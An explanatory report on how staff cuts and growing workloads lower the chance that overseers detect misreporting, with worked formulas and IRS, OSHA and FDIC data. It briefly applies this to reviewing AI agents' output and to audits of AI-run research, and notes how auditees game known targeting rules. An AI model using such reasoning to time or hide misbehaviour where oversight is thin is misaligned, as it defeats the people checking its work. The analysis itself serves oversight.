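# Detecting misreporting and misbehaviour when oversight capacity shrinks

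## What determines the chance of being caught

Tax authorities, bank supervisors and environmental regulators can check only a fraction of the activity they oversee, and they accept the rest as reported. Their oversight capacity, meaning how much they can check in a given period, depends on how many people they employ and on the skill, time and tools those people have. Capacity falls when an agency loses staff, as several US government agencies did in 2025 and 2026. It can also fall behind when staffing holds steady but the work grows, as when more people file tax returns or when a company's AI agents (AI systems that use software tools to act over many steps with limited human direction) produce more work than its staff can read.

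Either way, any one violation becomes less likely to be detected. The size of the drop depends on a few quantities multiplied together.

### Coverage, sensitivity and their product

Noncompliance is any breach of a rule by someone subject to oversight, such as a factory that discharges more waste than its permit allows. Misreporting is noncompliance that consists of a false or incomplete report, such as a return in which the factory's manager understates the discharge. An examination is an overseer's check of one report, site, firm or piece of work. Examples include tax audits, site inspections and human reviews of an AI agent's output.

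Coverage, written c, is the share of the overseen population or activity that the overseer examines in a period. It is often very small. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the United States tax authority, examined 0.36% of individual returns and 0.57% of corporation returns for tax years 2015 to 2023, according to Big Ideas for Small Business, which cites the agency's 2025 Data Book. Rates vary widely among taxpayers. For 2021, the Data Book's *Compliance presence* section gives a rate of 6.6% for people who reported $10 million or more and 0.9% for those who reported between $1 million and $5 million.

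Examination sensitivity, written d, is the probability that an examination finds a violation when there is one. It is much harder to observe than coverage, because examiners leave no record of the violations they miss. Engineers who test metal structures for cracks estimate sensitivity by giving inspectors parts with cracks the engineers already know about and measuring the proportion they detect, as AFGROW's *Basic Considerations in Quantifying NDI Capability* explains (NDI is nondestructive inspection). Statistical Engineering, a site on the statistics of such tests, warns against the cheaper method of using cracks that inspectors happened to find in service. Those are the easiest cracks to find, so an inspection that catches about 50% can appear to catch 90%. An agency that judges its examiners by the violations they find can overestimate d for the same reason.

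For tax, there is at least a statistical estimate. Feinstein (1991), in *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection*, used 5,317 returns that the IRS had audited for research, and modelled taxpayers' evasion separately from examiners' success in detecting it. He estimated that the average examiner found about half of unreported income. Examiners differed widely, and those differences accounted for at least as much of the variation in detected evasion as differences between taxpayers did. Feinstein advised caution about the 50% figure because it is statistically hard to tell a taxpayer who hid little from an examiner who missed a lot. The figure is also only a rough guide to d, because it is a share of unreported income and d is a probability.

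Sensitivity depends on how much work goes into each examination. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (2026) gives the arithmetic for a common check, in which an auditor compares a reported rate with the rate in a sample and raises an alarm only if the gap is too big to be sampling noise. For a reported rate of 50%, the gap must exceed about 3.1 percentage points with a sample of 1,000 and about 9.8 points with a sample of 100. If the report is wrong by 5 points, the auditor will detect the error nearly nine times in ten with the larger sample and about one time in six with the smaller one.

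Coverage and sensitivity together give the detection probability, p, which is the probability that the overseer finds a given violation in a period. Two things have to happen. An examiner has to pick up the report that contains the violation, and then has to notice it. If the agency chooses reports at random, every report has the same chance c of examination, whether or not anything is wrong with it. Given an examination, the chance of noticing is d. So

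p = c × d.

This calculation assumes that examiners choose reports at random. If they start with reports that look suspicious, and their suspicions are better than chance, a report containing a violation has a greater than c chance of being examined, so the product understates p.

Even full coverage does not catch everything, because p then equals d. Derman, Lieberman and Ross (1983) studied this case as the "proofreader problem" in *Inspections with Unknown Detection Probabilities*. The task is to estimate how many units in a batch are defective when inspectors check every unit, each with a different and unknown chance of spotting a defect. Nuclear inspectors similarly distinguish quantity from thoroughness. The safeguards glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) describes effort in the field by its frequency and intensity, and one of its examples of intensity is a check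 of fresh fuel with a 50% probability of detecting gross defects.

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, describe an auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls (c = 0.4) and spots a deficiency with probability d = 0.8, which gives p = 0.32. They conclude that the way to raise p is a higher detection rate or better targeting, not more auditors. The formula alone does not support that preference, because a 10% rise in either c or d raises p by 10%. They prefer to raise d because they expect automated checks to do so at almost no cost. But d cannot exceed 1, so perfect detection would raise p in their example only from 0.32 to 0.40, while inspecting all 20 controls at the original detection rate would raise it to 0.80.

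### An agency with 20 examiners

If an agency receives 10,000 reports a year and its 20 examiners each complete 25 examinations, it examines 500 reports, so the share examined, c, is 5%. If the chance that an examination detects a false report, d, is 0.6, then the chance of being caught is p = 0.05 × 0.6 = 3%. A person who files one false report has a 97% chance of not being caught that year.

If the agency then loses 30% of its examiners, the remaining 14 complete 350 examinations, c falls to 3.5%, and p falls to 2.1%. If they also rush, and d falls from 0.6 to 0.5, p falls to 1.75%. The chance of detection has then dropped by about 42% (0.7 × 0.83 ≈ 0.58), while staffing and the number of examinations have each dropped by 30%. A drop of similar size has occurred at the IRS, which started 27% fewer examinations of people with incomes above $400,000 in fiscal 2025 than in the year before,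 according to Treasury inspector general data reported by Taxgirl (2026), a tax news site.

That is an absolute cut, where fewer examiners have the same workload. In a relative cut, the number of examiners stays the same but the workload grows. If all 20 examiners stay but the number of reports rises 43%, to about 14,300, the agency still examines 500, so c is again 3.5% and p is again 2.1%, the same as after the 30% staff cut.

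Someone who files a false report has the same chance of being caught after either cut, but the two cuts look different in the agency's statistics. Suppose that one report in ten contains a violation. Before any change, there are 1,000 violations, of which the examiners find 30 and miss 970. After the absolute cut, they find 21. After the relative cut, there are about 1,430 violations and the examiners still find 30, so the annual number found stays the same while the number missed rises from 970 to about 1,400.

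Real agencies often face growing workloads and shrinking resources at the same time. The IRS says that over the past decade it has had more returns and fewer resources to examine them. It examined 0.60% of individual returns and 0.97% of corporation returns for tax years 2010 to 2018, according to the *Compliance Presence* section for fiscal 2019. The later figures of 0.36% and 0.57% are about 40% lower, and because the two periods share four tax years, the fall between the years they don't share was probably steeper. In workplace safety, EHS Today's *Workplace Death, Injury Rates Still Too High* cites a calculation by the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, that the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has enough inspectors to visit each workplace once every 191 years, compared with once every 84 years in 1991. Those intervals are 1/c, so annual coverage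 fell from about 1.2% to about 0.5%. Georgetown University's *Kalmanovitz Practitioner Fellow Debbie Berkowitz Quoted in AFL-CIO Report* gives the federation's explanation that OSHA's responsibilities grew immensely while governments cut its resources.

### More than one period

A violation that escapes this year may still come to light next year, if it continues or if traces of it remain. It escapes one period with probability 1 − p and escapes k periods in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that the overseer finds it within k periods is therefore

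1 − (1 − p)^k.

Over five years, the 20-examiner agency finds 14.1% of such violations before the staff cut and 8.4% after it, when examiners also work in haste. Darapaneni and colleagues apply the same formula to their auditor, whose chance of detection rises from 0.32 in one annual audit to 0.686 over three.

The formula holds only if detection in each period is independent of the others and has the same probability p. Repeated checks that share a blind spot break that condition, and so do lasting differences between violators. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025), a theoretical paper on inspectors with limited capacity, points out that a detection rate that declines over time can simply reflect selection among cases that had different rates all along. If half the violators face a 5% annual chance of being caught and half face 1%, the average is 3%. Over five years, 13.8% are caught,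 close to the 14.1% the formula gives. Over fifty years, the formula gives 78% but only 66% are caught, because the easily caught leave the pool early and most of those who remain are hard to catch.

Detection delay is the time between a violation and its discovery. If the chance of detection in each period is a constant p, the expected delay is E = 1/p periods. This is because one period always passes, and with probability 1 − p the violation is still undetected and the expected remaining delay is again E, so E = 1 + (1 − p)E.

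| | Before | 30% fewer examiners | Fewer examiners and hastier work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations a year | 500 | 350 | 350 |
| Coverage c | 5% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Sensitivity d | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Detection probability p | 3% | 2.1% | 1.75% |
| Found within five years | 14.1% | 10.1% | 8.4% |
| Expected delay (1/p) | 33 years | 48 years | 57 years |

If a tax audit takes 57 years to arrive, most violations in practice never surface, because firms close, records disappear and legal time limits run out. If the law closed each report after three years, the share of violations the agency found in time would fall from 8.7% before the cuts to 5.2% after both.

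Measured delays look far shorter, partly because they cover only the cases somebody discovered. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) on fraud by people against their own employers, puts the typical duration before detection at 12 months across 2,402 cases. That figure excludes undiscovered frauds, however long they have run, and ACFE acknowledges that its cases do not cover all occupational fraud.

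### Found, missed and committed

People who discuss enforcement figures tend to confuse the number of violations committed, the number an agency finds, and the share it finds (p). The number found is the number committed multiplied by p. An agency normally observes only the number found.

After the staff cut and the haste, the agency's p is 1.75%. If some people notice the thinner oversight and violations rise from 1,000 to 1,200 in response, the examiners will find 21, down from 30. A minister could truthfully announce that detected violations had fallen by 30%, even though violations had risen by 20% and the number that escaped detection had risen from 970 to 1,179. Violations would have to rise by more than 71% before the examiners found more of them than they did at the start.

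The hit rate, the share of examinations that find a violation, does not reveal the change either. It was 6% before (30 out of 500) and is still 6% now (21 out of 350). More of the reports are false, but the examiners miss a larger share of the violations in the reports they examine, and in this example the two effects cancel out.

An overseer can also be almost certain of finding at least one violation while missing nearly all of them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a proposal for auditing AI research that AI systems carry out, calculates that if a quarter of audits would turn up a failure, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one. This is the repeated-examination formula with 25% in place of p. At a 1% failure rate, the same chance takes 459 audits, so the proposal would have auditors rely on risk cues when failures are rarer. One failure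 is enough for the proposal's purpose, which is to trigger closer scrutiny of a whole unit, but the chance of finding at least one is a poor guide to whether any particular violation will be caught. The 20-examiner agency, with its 6% hit rate, is practically sure to find at least one false report every year, both before and after the cuts, but it never finds more than 3% of the total.

Examiners miss some violations, so calculating the total requires an estimate of what they missed. Using the 1985 research audits, Feinstein estimated that for every dollar of unreported income examiners detected, the true total was $1.96, with a 90% confidence interval from about $1.47 to $2.45.

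## How staff cuts change the number and depth of examinations

When the agency in the last section lost 30% of its examiners, it did 30% fewer examinations. Managers at a real agency could instead keep up the number of examinations but spend less time on each, give difficult cases to less experienced examiners, or stop opening new cases until the remaining staff have finished the old ones. All of these make detection less likely or slower, but some barely affect the agency's annual figures.

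### Ways to absorb a cut

Doing fewer examinations lowers coverage, c. If equally skilled people spend as long on each examination as before, sensitivity, d, stays the same and the detection probability, p, falls in proportion to staff. The Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (2026) reports that inspectors general, who audit US government departments from within, are completing fewer audits and investigations as their own staffs shrink.

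Shorter examinations lower d instead. If an agency has H hours of examiners' time for N reports and spends h hours on each examination, it can examine H/h reports, so

p = (H / hN) × d(h),

where d(h) is the sensitivity of an examination that lasts h hours. Suppose that the 20-examiner agency spends 40 hours on each examination, with d = 0.6, and that a 28-hour examination would have d = 0.5. After losing 30% of its hours, the agency can still examine 500 reports for 28 hours each, which gives p = 5% × 0.5 = 2.5%. If it examines 350 reports for the full 40 hours, p is 2.1%. Shortening does less damage here because the last 12 hours add little. The opposite is true of a case so complicated that an examiner needs 30 hours just to understand the accounts. If the agency had already chosen the length that finds the most violations per hour, small cuts of either kind would cost the same, because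 at that length 1% less time lowers d by 1%.

Losing experienced examiners also lowers d, even if nobody works faster. Suppose 10 of the 20 examiners are veterans who find 80% of the violations in the cases they examine, and the other 10 are newer and find 40%, for an average of 60%. If the six who leave are all veterans, average sensitivity falls to 51% and p falls from 3% to 1.8%. If all six are newer staff, average sensitivity rises to 69% and p falls only to 2.4%. The same 30% cut lowers the chance of detection by 40% in the first case and 20% in the second.

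A pause in new cases mainly lengthens detection delay. Examiners keep finding violations in the cases they already have, so the current year's results don't fall while unexamined reports wait. If the legal time limit for examining a report passes while it waits, the report is never examined, and the pause also lowers c.

The IRS ran out of time to examine a group of American partnerships, which are businesses that pass their profits to their partners to be taxed. In October 2023 it wrote to 483 partnerships with a discrepancy in their balance sheets, according to *The IRS Has Yet to Develop a Successful Strategy* (2026), a report by the agency's watchdog, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA). The IRS accepted 138 of the explanations and rejected 182, and 163 partnerships did not reply. In April 2024 officials decided not to examine any of the 345 without an accepted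 explanation, because they lacked staff and too little was left of the three years the law generally allows. The IRS was expanding at the time, so staff cuts were not the cause. Duplicated steps in the letter campaign caused part of the delay.

### The IRS after the 2025 cuts

The IRS hired heavily with money from the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, and its examination and collection staff peaked at 27,217 at the end of fiscal 2024, in September. The staff fell to 19,612 a year later and to 17,517 by January 2026, 36% below the peak. These figures come from TIGTA's *Trends in Compliance Activities Through Fiscal Year 2025*, published in August 2026, as reported in Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections, TIGTA says*. The other figures in the table below come from Taxgirl's fuller account of the same report.

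| | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examination and collection staff, year end | 20,098 | 27,217 | 19,612 |
| New examinations, individuals above $400,000 | about 35,000 | about 58,000 | about 43,000 |
| New examinations, partnerships | 6,709 | 2,285 | 1,589 |
| Additional tax proposed by examiners | $31.9 billion | $29.0 billion | $26.8 billion |
| Revenue from examinations | $7.1 billion | $10.0 billion | $6.5 billion |
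| Revenue from collection | $69.8 billion | $82.1 billion | $81.8 billion |

TIGTA reports that new examinations of individuals fell 30% between fiscal 2024 and 2025, but its counts by income imply a fall of 21%, from about 387,000 to 307,000. The Taxpayer Advocate Service, an office within the IRS, found that the IRS opened over 120,000 fewer audits in 2025 than the year before, according to *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*, a Reuters story in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald. That fits the 30% figure better, though the Service's count and TIGTA's may not cover the same kinds of audit.

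Some of the fall occurred because the division that audits small businesses and self-employed people put new examinations on hold from March 2025 until the fiscal year ended in September. Its managers did not know what resources they would have. That division usually accounts for the largest share of enforcement revenue, according to The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump's Staffing Cuts* (2026). The hold probably did not apply to every audit, since a complete stop for seven months would have cut the year's total by more than half if audits normally start at a steady rate.

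Partnership audits fell much more, by 76% in two years, but the 2025 cuts can explain only a small part of this. Most of the decline came in fiscal 2024, when new partnership audits fell by 66% while total examination and collection staff grew by 35%. TIGTA attributes the two-year decline first to a reorganisation, shifting staff and delayed training, and then to the workforce reductions. An agency can lose examination time even while it grows, because moving staff between units and training new staff take time away from audits.

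Coverage of large partnerships had been falling for much longer. Between tax years 2011 and 2023, the number of returns from partnerships with at least $10 million in assets rose from 140,577 to 334,686, and the share examined fell from 2.7% to less than 0.1%, according to TIGTA. Those rates imply about 3,800 examinations for 2011 and fewer than 335 for 2023. If the IRS had kept examining 3,800 returns a year, growth in filings alone would have lowered coverage to about 1.1%, so most of the decline came from fewer examinations. The 2023 rate may still rise a little because the time limit for examining those returns has not passed, but the rate was already 0.1% for 2019.

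The IRS had planned to use the new money to raise that rate to 1% for tax year 2026. Congress has since taken back $41.8 billion of the enforcement funding, and the unit that examines partnerships and similar businesses lost more than 20% of its 1,079 employees during 2025. Managers told TIGTA they would have to reconsider the goal.

Less is known about depth. TIGTA's *Snapshot Report* (2026) states that about 33% of revenue agents, who audit the financial records of people and businesses, left the IRS between January 2025 and January 2026. Accounting Today's *IRS needed to backfill thousands of jobs after cutbacks* gives the number as 3,864. Across the whole agency, many of those who left had at least 11 years' service. The IRS lost about 30% of all employees, including 40% of those aged 55 or over and 43% of those under 25. The loss of older staff makes a drop in sensitivity likely, although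 age is only a rough guide to skill at finding violations, and the agency-wide figures cover many jobs besides auditing.

The IRS assigned most replacements to work other than examinations. Of the 2,287 people it hired for taxpayer services between September 2025 and January 2026, all but 49 were to answer taxpayers' questions by phone. In February 2026 it also moved 1,173 employees from other units into taxpayer services against their will, more than half of them from grades that often include senior and highly specialised staff. The moves were for 120 days, and the IRS extended most of them for another 120.

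There are also signs that examinations are becoming lighter. Additional tax proposed after field examinations, in which an agent usually meets the taxpayer or inspects the books in person, fell from $24.1 billion in fiscal 2023 to $19.1 billion in fiscal 2025, according to Taxgirl. The amount from audits by post rose from $6.0 billion to $7.7 billion in fiscal 2025. But these dollar totals do not measure how many hours examiners spent on each case or what they missed.

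### Why revenue lags behind staffing

The IRS closed 505,514 audits in fiscal 2024 (IRS release, 2025) and 497,621 in fiscal 2025 (IRS Data Book). Closures fell by only 1.6%, although the IRS opened at least a fifth fewer individual audits in fiscal 2025. Audits can take years to close, and examiners were still finishing cases from earlier years. After an audit closes, the IRS receives any additional tax only when the taxpayer pays, which may be after an appeal.

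Year-end staff counts also exaggerate how much capacity the IRS lost during the year. The agency grew through fiscal 2024 and shrank through fiscal 2025, so the average of its opening and closing headcounts barely changed, from about 23,700 to 23,400. That crude average probably overstates the staff time available in 2025, because employees who accepted a deferred resignation could stop working but stay on the payroll for months. Across the whole IRS, regular working hours fell by 14% between 2024 and 2025, while overtime hours rose by 12%, according to Federal News Network's *Amid staffing cuts, IRS sees overtime hours spike*. About 300 employees claimed to have worked more than 12 hours in a day.

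Headcount can be a misleading measure of examination capacity. The division that oversees charities, pension plans and government bodies had 39% more employees in fiscal 2025 than in fiscal 2021, but two of its main units completed 15% and 16% fewer examinations, according to TIGTA's *Statistical Trends of the Tax Exempt and Government Entities Division* (2026). The 2025 total of 2,171 employees still included 723 who had taken an offer to leave. Without them, the division had 1,448 employees, 7% fewer than in 2021.

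Productivity figures have the same problem. Revenue per employee in the IRS's automated collection unit, which pursues tax that people are known to owe, rose 88% in fiscal 2025. But that figure is a full year's revenue divided by the number of staff left at the end of the year, and the agency had recently restarted collection notices that it paused during the pandemic. TIGTA warned against treating the increase as a simple gain in productivity.

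If revenue lags behind new audits by years, something other than the drop in new audits must explain the sudden 35% fall in examination revenue, from $10.0 billion to $6.5 billion. Staff departures may have delayed cases close to completion. TIGTA noted that some of the declines could reverse as more audits close, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*. A few large cases can also change the total substantially. In fiscal 2025, a relatively small number of corporate audits produced nearly half of the additional tax examiners recommended, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Corporate audits remain high impact despite lower audit counts* (2026). Fiscal 2024 was also an unusually good year, and the $6.5 billion was about 8% below examination revenue in fiscal 2023.

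Total tax receipts rose by 4.2% in fiscal 2025, to a record $5.3 trillion before adjusting for inflation. Examination revenue was about 0.1% of that, so even a large fall hardly affects the total. Individual income tax receipts rose by $232 billion (Bramwell, 2026, *IRS Tax Revenue Surged to Record High in FY 2025*), 66 times the $3.5 billion fall in examination revenue. Collection, which makes up 87% of enforcement revenue, held steady with help from the restarted notices. Total receipts would also be a poor measure of any rise in cheating by people who had noticed that audits were rarer, because ordinary changes in income would affect receipts far more.

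More of the effect of the staff cuts should appear later. Treasury officials told Reuters that enforcement revenue rose by 12% in the first five months of fiscal 2026. This could happen even with far fewer staff if most of the money came from old debts and audits begun earlier. The extra enforcement money from the Inflation Reduction Act ran out in December 2025, and Taxgirl reports that estimated enforcement spending for fiscal 2026 is 29% below the previous year's.

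### Does detection fall in proportion to staff?

How managers assign their staff can affect the number of audits more than how many staff they have. In fiscal 2025, IRS staff fell by just over a quarter. New audits of individuals and partnerships fell roughly in proportion, by between 21% and 30% for individuals and by 30% for partnerships. But the IRS started 17% more audits of large corporations that year, CBS News reports. Staff at the end of fiscal 2025 were only 2% below the 2023 level, but over those two years new audits of people with incomes above $400,000 rose by about 23% and those of partnerships fell by 76%.

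A count of new audits also leaves out what happens during each one. If examiners have less time or experience, they may miss more of the tax that a company owes, and detection falls by more than the number of audits does. They may instead drop only their weakest claims, which the company would have contested successfully. In that case, the tax the IRS collects falls by less than the additional tax its examiners propose.

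Partnership audits provide only weak evidence on whether staff cuts make examinations less thorough. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) reported that the share of audits that ended with no change to the return rose from 44% for tax year 2014 to 47% for 2021, while the number of audits fell. Examiners may have missed more errors, but they may also have selected more returns without errors, and the share could still change as open cases close.

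Proportionality is hardest to test at an agency that cannot choose to do fewer examinations. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits and supervises many smaller American banks, lost experienced examiners in 2025 as the federal government reduced its workforce. Federal law requires a full on-site examination of each insured bank at least every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks in good condition. As long as the FDIC meets those deadlines, losing staff does not reduce coverage, but it must reduce the time and skill that go into each examination.

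Suppose examiners visit every bank once a year and each visit has a 60% chance of uncovering a bank that reports bad loans as good ones. If staff cuts leave examiners with less time and experience, and that chance falls to 40%, the share of such banks that escape two examinations in a row rises from 16% to 36%, assuming the two results are independent. The expected delay before discovery rises from 20 months to 30, although the supervisor could still report that it had examined every bank on time.

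Hiring would not quickly restore the lost ability to detect problems, because new bank examiners need several years of training, much of it from experienced colleagues who are now in short supply. To measure the loss, the FDIC could have its strongest remaining examiners repeat a random sample of examinations without seeing the first results, and count the problems the first team missed. That would take those examiners away from examinations the law requires.

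## Choosing what to examine with fewer examiners

Most agencies, unlike the FDIC, can choose which examinations to drop when they lose staff. If they drop the ones that matter least, a 30% cut in examinations could reduce what the agency finds by far less than 30%.

### Average and marginal yield

Targeting means choosing what to examine by its predicted risk or yield instead of at random. The yield of an examination is the benefit the agency seeks from it, such as unpaid tax recovered, pollution prevented or injuries avoided. Average yield is the total yield divided by the number of examinations. Marginal yield is the amount one more examination would add or one fewer would lose.

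The average yield of an audit can be much higher than the yield lost by cutting one. Suppose a tax office audits ten returns, which hide $40,000, $20,000, $12,000, $9,000, $7,000, $5,000, $3,000, $2,000, $1,000 and $1,000 of unpaid tax, and its auditors find all of it. The average yield is $10,000, but if the office has to give up one audit and drops the last on the list, it loses only $1,000.

The argument that modest cuts do little harm relies on this gap. Examiners can rank cases by risk and drop the lowest-ranked first when they run short of time, so the examinations they lose would have found little. This holds only if the ranking is good, the agency sticks to it, and there is little to find in the lowest-ranked cases.

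### How well regulators know whom to inspect

The best evidence on ranking comes from an experiment in Gujarat, India. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014) worked with the state's pollution regulator on 960 industrial plants between 2009 and 2011. For half the plants, officers continued to choose which to inspect and when. The other half received extra inspections on a random schedule, so officers could not direct those visits towards plants they suspected. These plants averaged 3.24 inspections a year, compared with 1.40 for the rest.

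The extra inspections had little effect on pollution. In an independent survey at the end, 61% of pollution readings at the ordinary plants were within the legal limit. At the plants with extra inspections, the share was 3.6 percentage points higher, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.087), and average pollution did not fall significantly. During the first year, the regulator found about twice as many plants over the limit in the group with extra inspections. But it found almost the same number in both groups at more than five times the limit (35 against 33), which suggests that officers already knew where most of the worst polluters were.

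In the published version of the study, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) used the experiment to model how the regulator chooses which plants to inspect. In their simulations, inspections assigned by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random. The regulator inspected half the plants less than once a year, but could inspect those it expected to be dirtiest ten times.

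The regulator did this with poor information. The *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (2018) takes the variation in pollution that a plant's basic characteristics do not explain and divides it into a part the regulator can observe and a part it cannot. The standard deviations are 0.111 and 0.866, so the regulator observed less than 2% of that variance. Even a weak signal can be useful, because a very dirty plant faces larger penalties and has more pollution to cut. In simulations, a regulator with little information did best by concentrating inspections on the few plants that looked dirtiest. With better information, it did better by spreading inspections more widely to reach plants that could clean up cheaply.

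Officers knew more about the plants than their pollution records contained. Plants polluting at more than five times the limit in the researchers' survey received about 0.67 more inspections over the next year than plants within it, after adjusting for the regulator's own recent readings. The regulator never saw the survey results, so officers were probably using other signs, such as complaints or observations from earlier visits. If that knowledge leaves with experienced officers, a staff cut also makes the ranking of plants worse.

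An experiment that adds inspections is imperfect evidence about removing them. The added inspections were random, whereas a cut removes inspections that officers chose, and the ones removed could be more or less useful than random ones. Raising visits from 1.4 to 3.2 a year is also weak evidence about cutting them to 0.7, since the first visit of the year may do more than the third. Plants may respond slowly to either change. Those with extra inspections noticed less than half of the increase, and a plant that loses inspections may keep running equipment it has already bought. About 30% of the regulator's usual inspections were for permits, and if officers had to keep doing those, a cut would fall on the other 70%.

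### Which cases agencies drop

An agency that ranks its cases well may still not drop the lowest-ranked ones. Complex cases take the most time, so a manager who drops one can keep several simple ones and complete more examinations. The law may also require some examinations regardless of yield.

In *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2023) studied in-person IRS audits of individuals for tax years 2010 to 2014. Over that period, the share of all individual returns that the IRS audited fell by 40%, from 0.92% to 0.56%, but the average yield of in-person audits hardly changed. They brought in $11.0 for each dollar of auditors' direct wages at the start and $11.2 at the end. The average should have risen if the IRS had dropped its least productive audits, so the audits it gave up would have yielded about as much as those it kept.

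A fall in tax evasion over the same years is unlikely to have hidden an improvement in selection. Such a fall would have made even well-chosen audits find less, but the researchers found that the yield of random IRS audits rose slightly.

The IRS could have chosen differently, because income alone is a good guide to yield.

| Taxpayer's place in the income distribution | Average cost of an audit | Revenue per $1 of cost |
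|---|---|---|
| Bottom half | $5,218 | $0.96 |
| 70th to 80th percentile | $5,221 | $1.58 |
| 90th to 99th percentile | $6,863 | $2.18 |
| Top 0.1% | $15,170 | $6.29 |

An audit of someone in the top 0.1% of the income distribution takes about 65 hours, compared with 28 for someone in the bottom half, but returns more than six times as much per dollar spent. The IRS nevertheless cut spending on auditors' time most deeply near the top, by 46% to 61% in the top tenth compared with 31% to 42% across the bottom half. IRS officials told the researchers that the agency's job is to ensure broad compliance with the tax code, not just to maximise revenue. That is a reasonable aim, but an agency that pursues it can't assume that its cuts fall on the least productive audits.

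The IRS also saves less than the average cost when it drops an audit, because it still pays for overheads such as its headquarters. Boning and colleagues estimate that about 27% of costs are fixed. On that basis, giving up audits of the top 0.1% loses about $8.60 for every dollar saved.

Corporate audits are harder to interpret. Holtzblatt reports in *Too Many IRS Audits of Big Businesses Result In No Change* that among corporations with more than $10 million in assets, the share of no-change audits, which leave the taxpayer's bill as it was, rose from 28% in 2010 to 38% in 2019. The IRS enforcement budget fell by 25% after inflation between 2010 and 2021. An agency that kept its most promising cases as it shrank should have seen the share of no-change audits fall.

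As with partnership audits, weaker examinations could explain the rise in audits that end with no change. If 80% of the companies the IRS audits have underpaid, and examiners show this 90% of the time, 28% of audits end with no change. If their success rate drops to 77.5%, the share rises to 38%. Tax specialists whom Holtzblatt questioned at a symposium favoured this kind of explanation. They thought an IRS with fewer staff could not compete with the accounting and law firms that large companies hire. The IRS had surveyed its own staff about the increase and received many theories but no definitive answer.

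Holtzblatt also reports that she and Jamie McGuire found that the return on field audits fell from $3.20 per dollar spent in 2010 to $2.70 in 2017. Boning and colleagues found no decline, but the two studies cover different audits, and Holtzblatt and McGuire counted only those that finished within about two years. If the IRS had dropped its weakest cases, the average yield would have risen, but neither study found an increase.

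### How much a cut loses

An agency that drops its lowest-ranked cases can still lose a lot if the ranking is wrong. Suppose the tax office with ten returns can now audit only seven. The table shows the unpaid tax in each return, in thousands of dollars, ordered by three different rankings. The office drops the last three returns in each ranking.

| Place in the ranking | Accurate ranking | Rough ranking | One large case looks clean |
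|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 12 |
| 3 | 12 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 9 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 7 | 12 | 5 |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 8 (dropped) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 9 (dropped) | 1 | 7 | 40 |
| 10 (dropped) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Share of unpaid tax lost | 4% | 10% | 42% |

If the office dropped three returns at random, it would lose 30% on average. With the rough ranking, it loses only 10%, even though most returns are in the wrong place, because the largest cases stay near the top. In the last column, the office ranks nine of the ten returns in the correct order but does worse than it would by dropping returns at random, because the biggest evader has filed a return that looks clean. People with a lot to hide have the most reason to file such returns.

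The size of the cut matters too. With the accurate ranking, each further audit dropped loses more unpaid tax than the one before. Dropping three audits loses 4% of the unpaid tax, dropping five loses 12% and dropping seven loses 28%.

The office in this example starts by auditing everything, including returns with almost nothing to find. An agency that examines only a small share of cases may have no such low-yield examinations to give up. The 20-examiner agency can examine only 500 reports a year, half the number that are false. With a perfect ranking, all 500 would be false, and at a sensitivity of 0.6 the examiners would find 300 violations. After a 30% cut they would examine 350 false reports and find 210 violations. That is ten times as many as with random selection, both before and after the cut, but the proportional loss is still 30%, because every examination given up would have been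 as useful as those that remain, unless some violations are more serious or easier to find than others.

### Better targeting of workplace inspections

An agency that has been targeting poorly can make up for some lost examinations by targeting better. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimated how much OSHA, the workplace safety agency, could gain this way. They used an OSHA programme that listed workplaces with high reported injury rates. When a local office could not inspect its whole list, software randomly chose which workplaces to inspect, so they could compare similar workplaces with and without an assigned inspection. On average, each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction.

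The researchers then used machine learning to identify which workplaces OSHA should have inspected. With the same number of inspections, OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces where an inspection was likely to prevent the most injuries. It could have prevented nearly as many by choosing those where it expected the most injuries. Past injury records, which OSHA relied on, are a weaker guide. The researchers explain in *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (The Regulatory Review, 2024) that a workplace with a bad record may have become safer since, and one that is still dangerous may not improve after an inspection.

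The gain remains when the models are trained only on data from earlier years. In their online appendix, Johnson and colleagues trained models on lists from 2001 to 2006 and used them to choose among workplaces on the lists from 2007 to 2010. The benefits were similar to those from models trained on the whole decade.

The upper end of the estimate implies that OSHA could have halved these inspections and still prevented as many injuries. But it could have prevented even more by targeting better and keeping all its inspectors. An agency can also adopt the better ranking only once, so it has to absorb the next cut some other way. Building the ranking requires analysts and reliable data, and a cut may take those too.

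### Why some examinations should stay random

If people know how an agency chooses cases, they can try to avoid being chosen. In 2008, OSHA's main inspection list included workplaces that had reported, per 100 full-time workers, at least 11 injuries serious enough to cause time off, restricted duties or a transfer. A second list included those with rates between 7 and 11. The two lists also had cut-offs of 9 and 5 for injuries that caused time off. An employer with a true rate of 12 who reported 4 would have stayed off both lists. The Regulatory Review's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* (2013) argues that targeting by injury rate alone sends inspectors to many firms that comply fully and misses firms whose low rates come from inaccurate reports.

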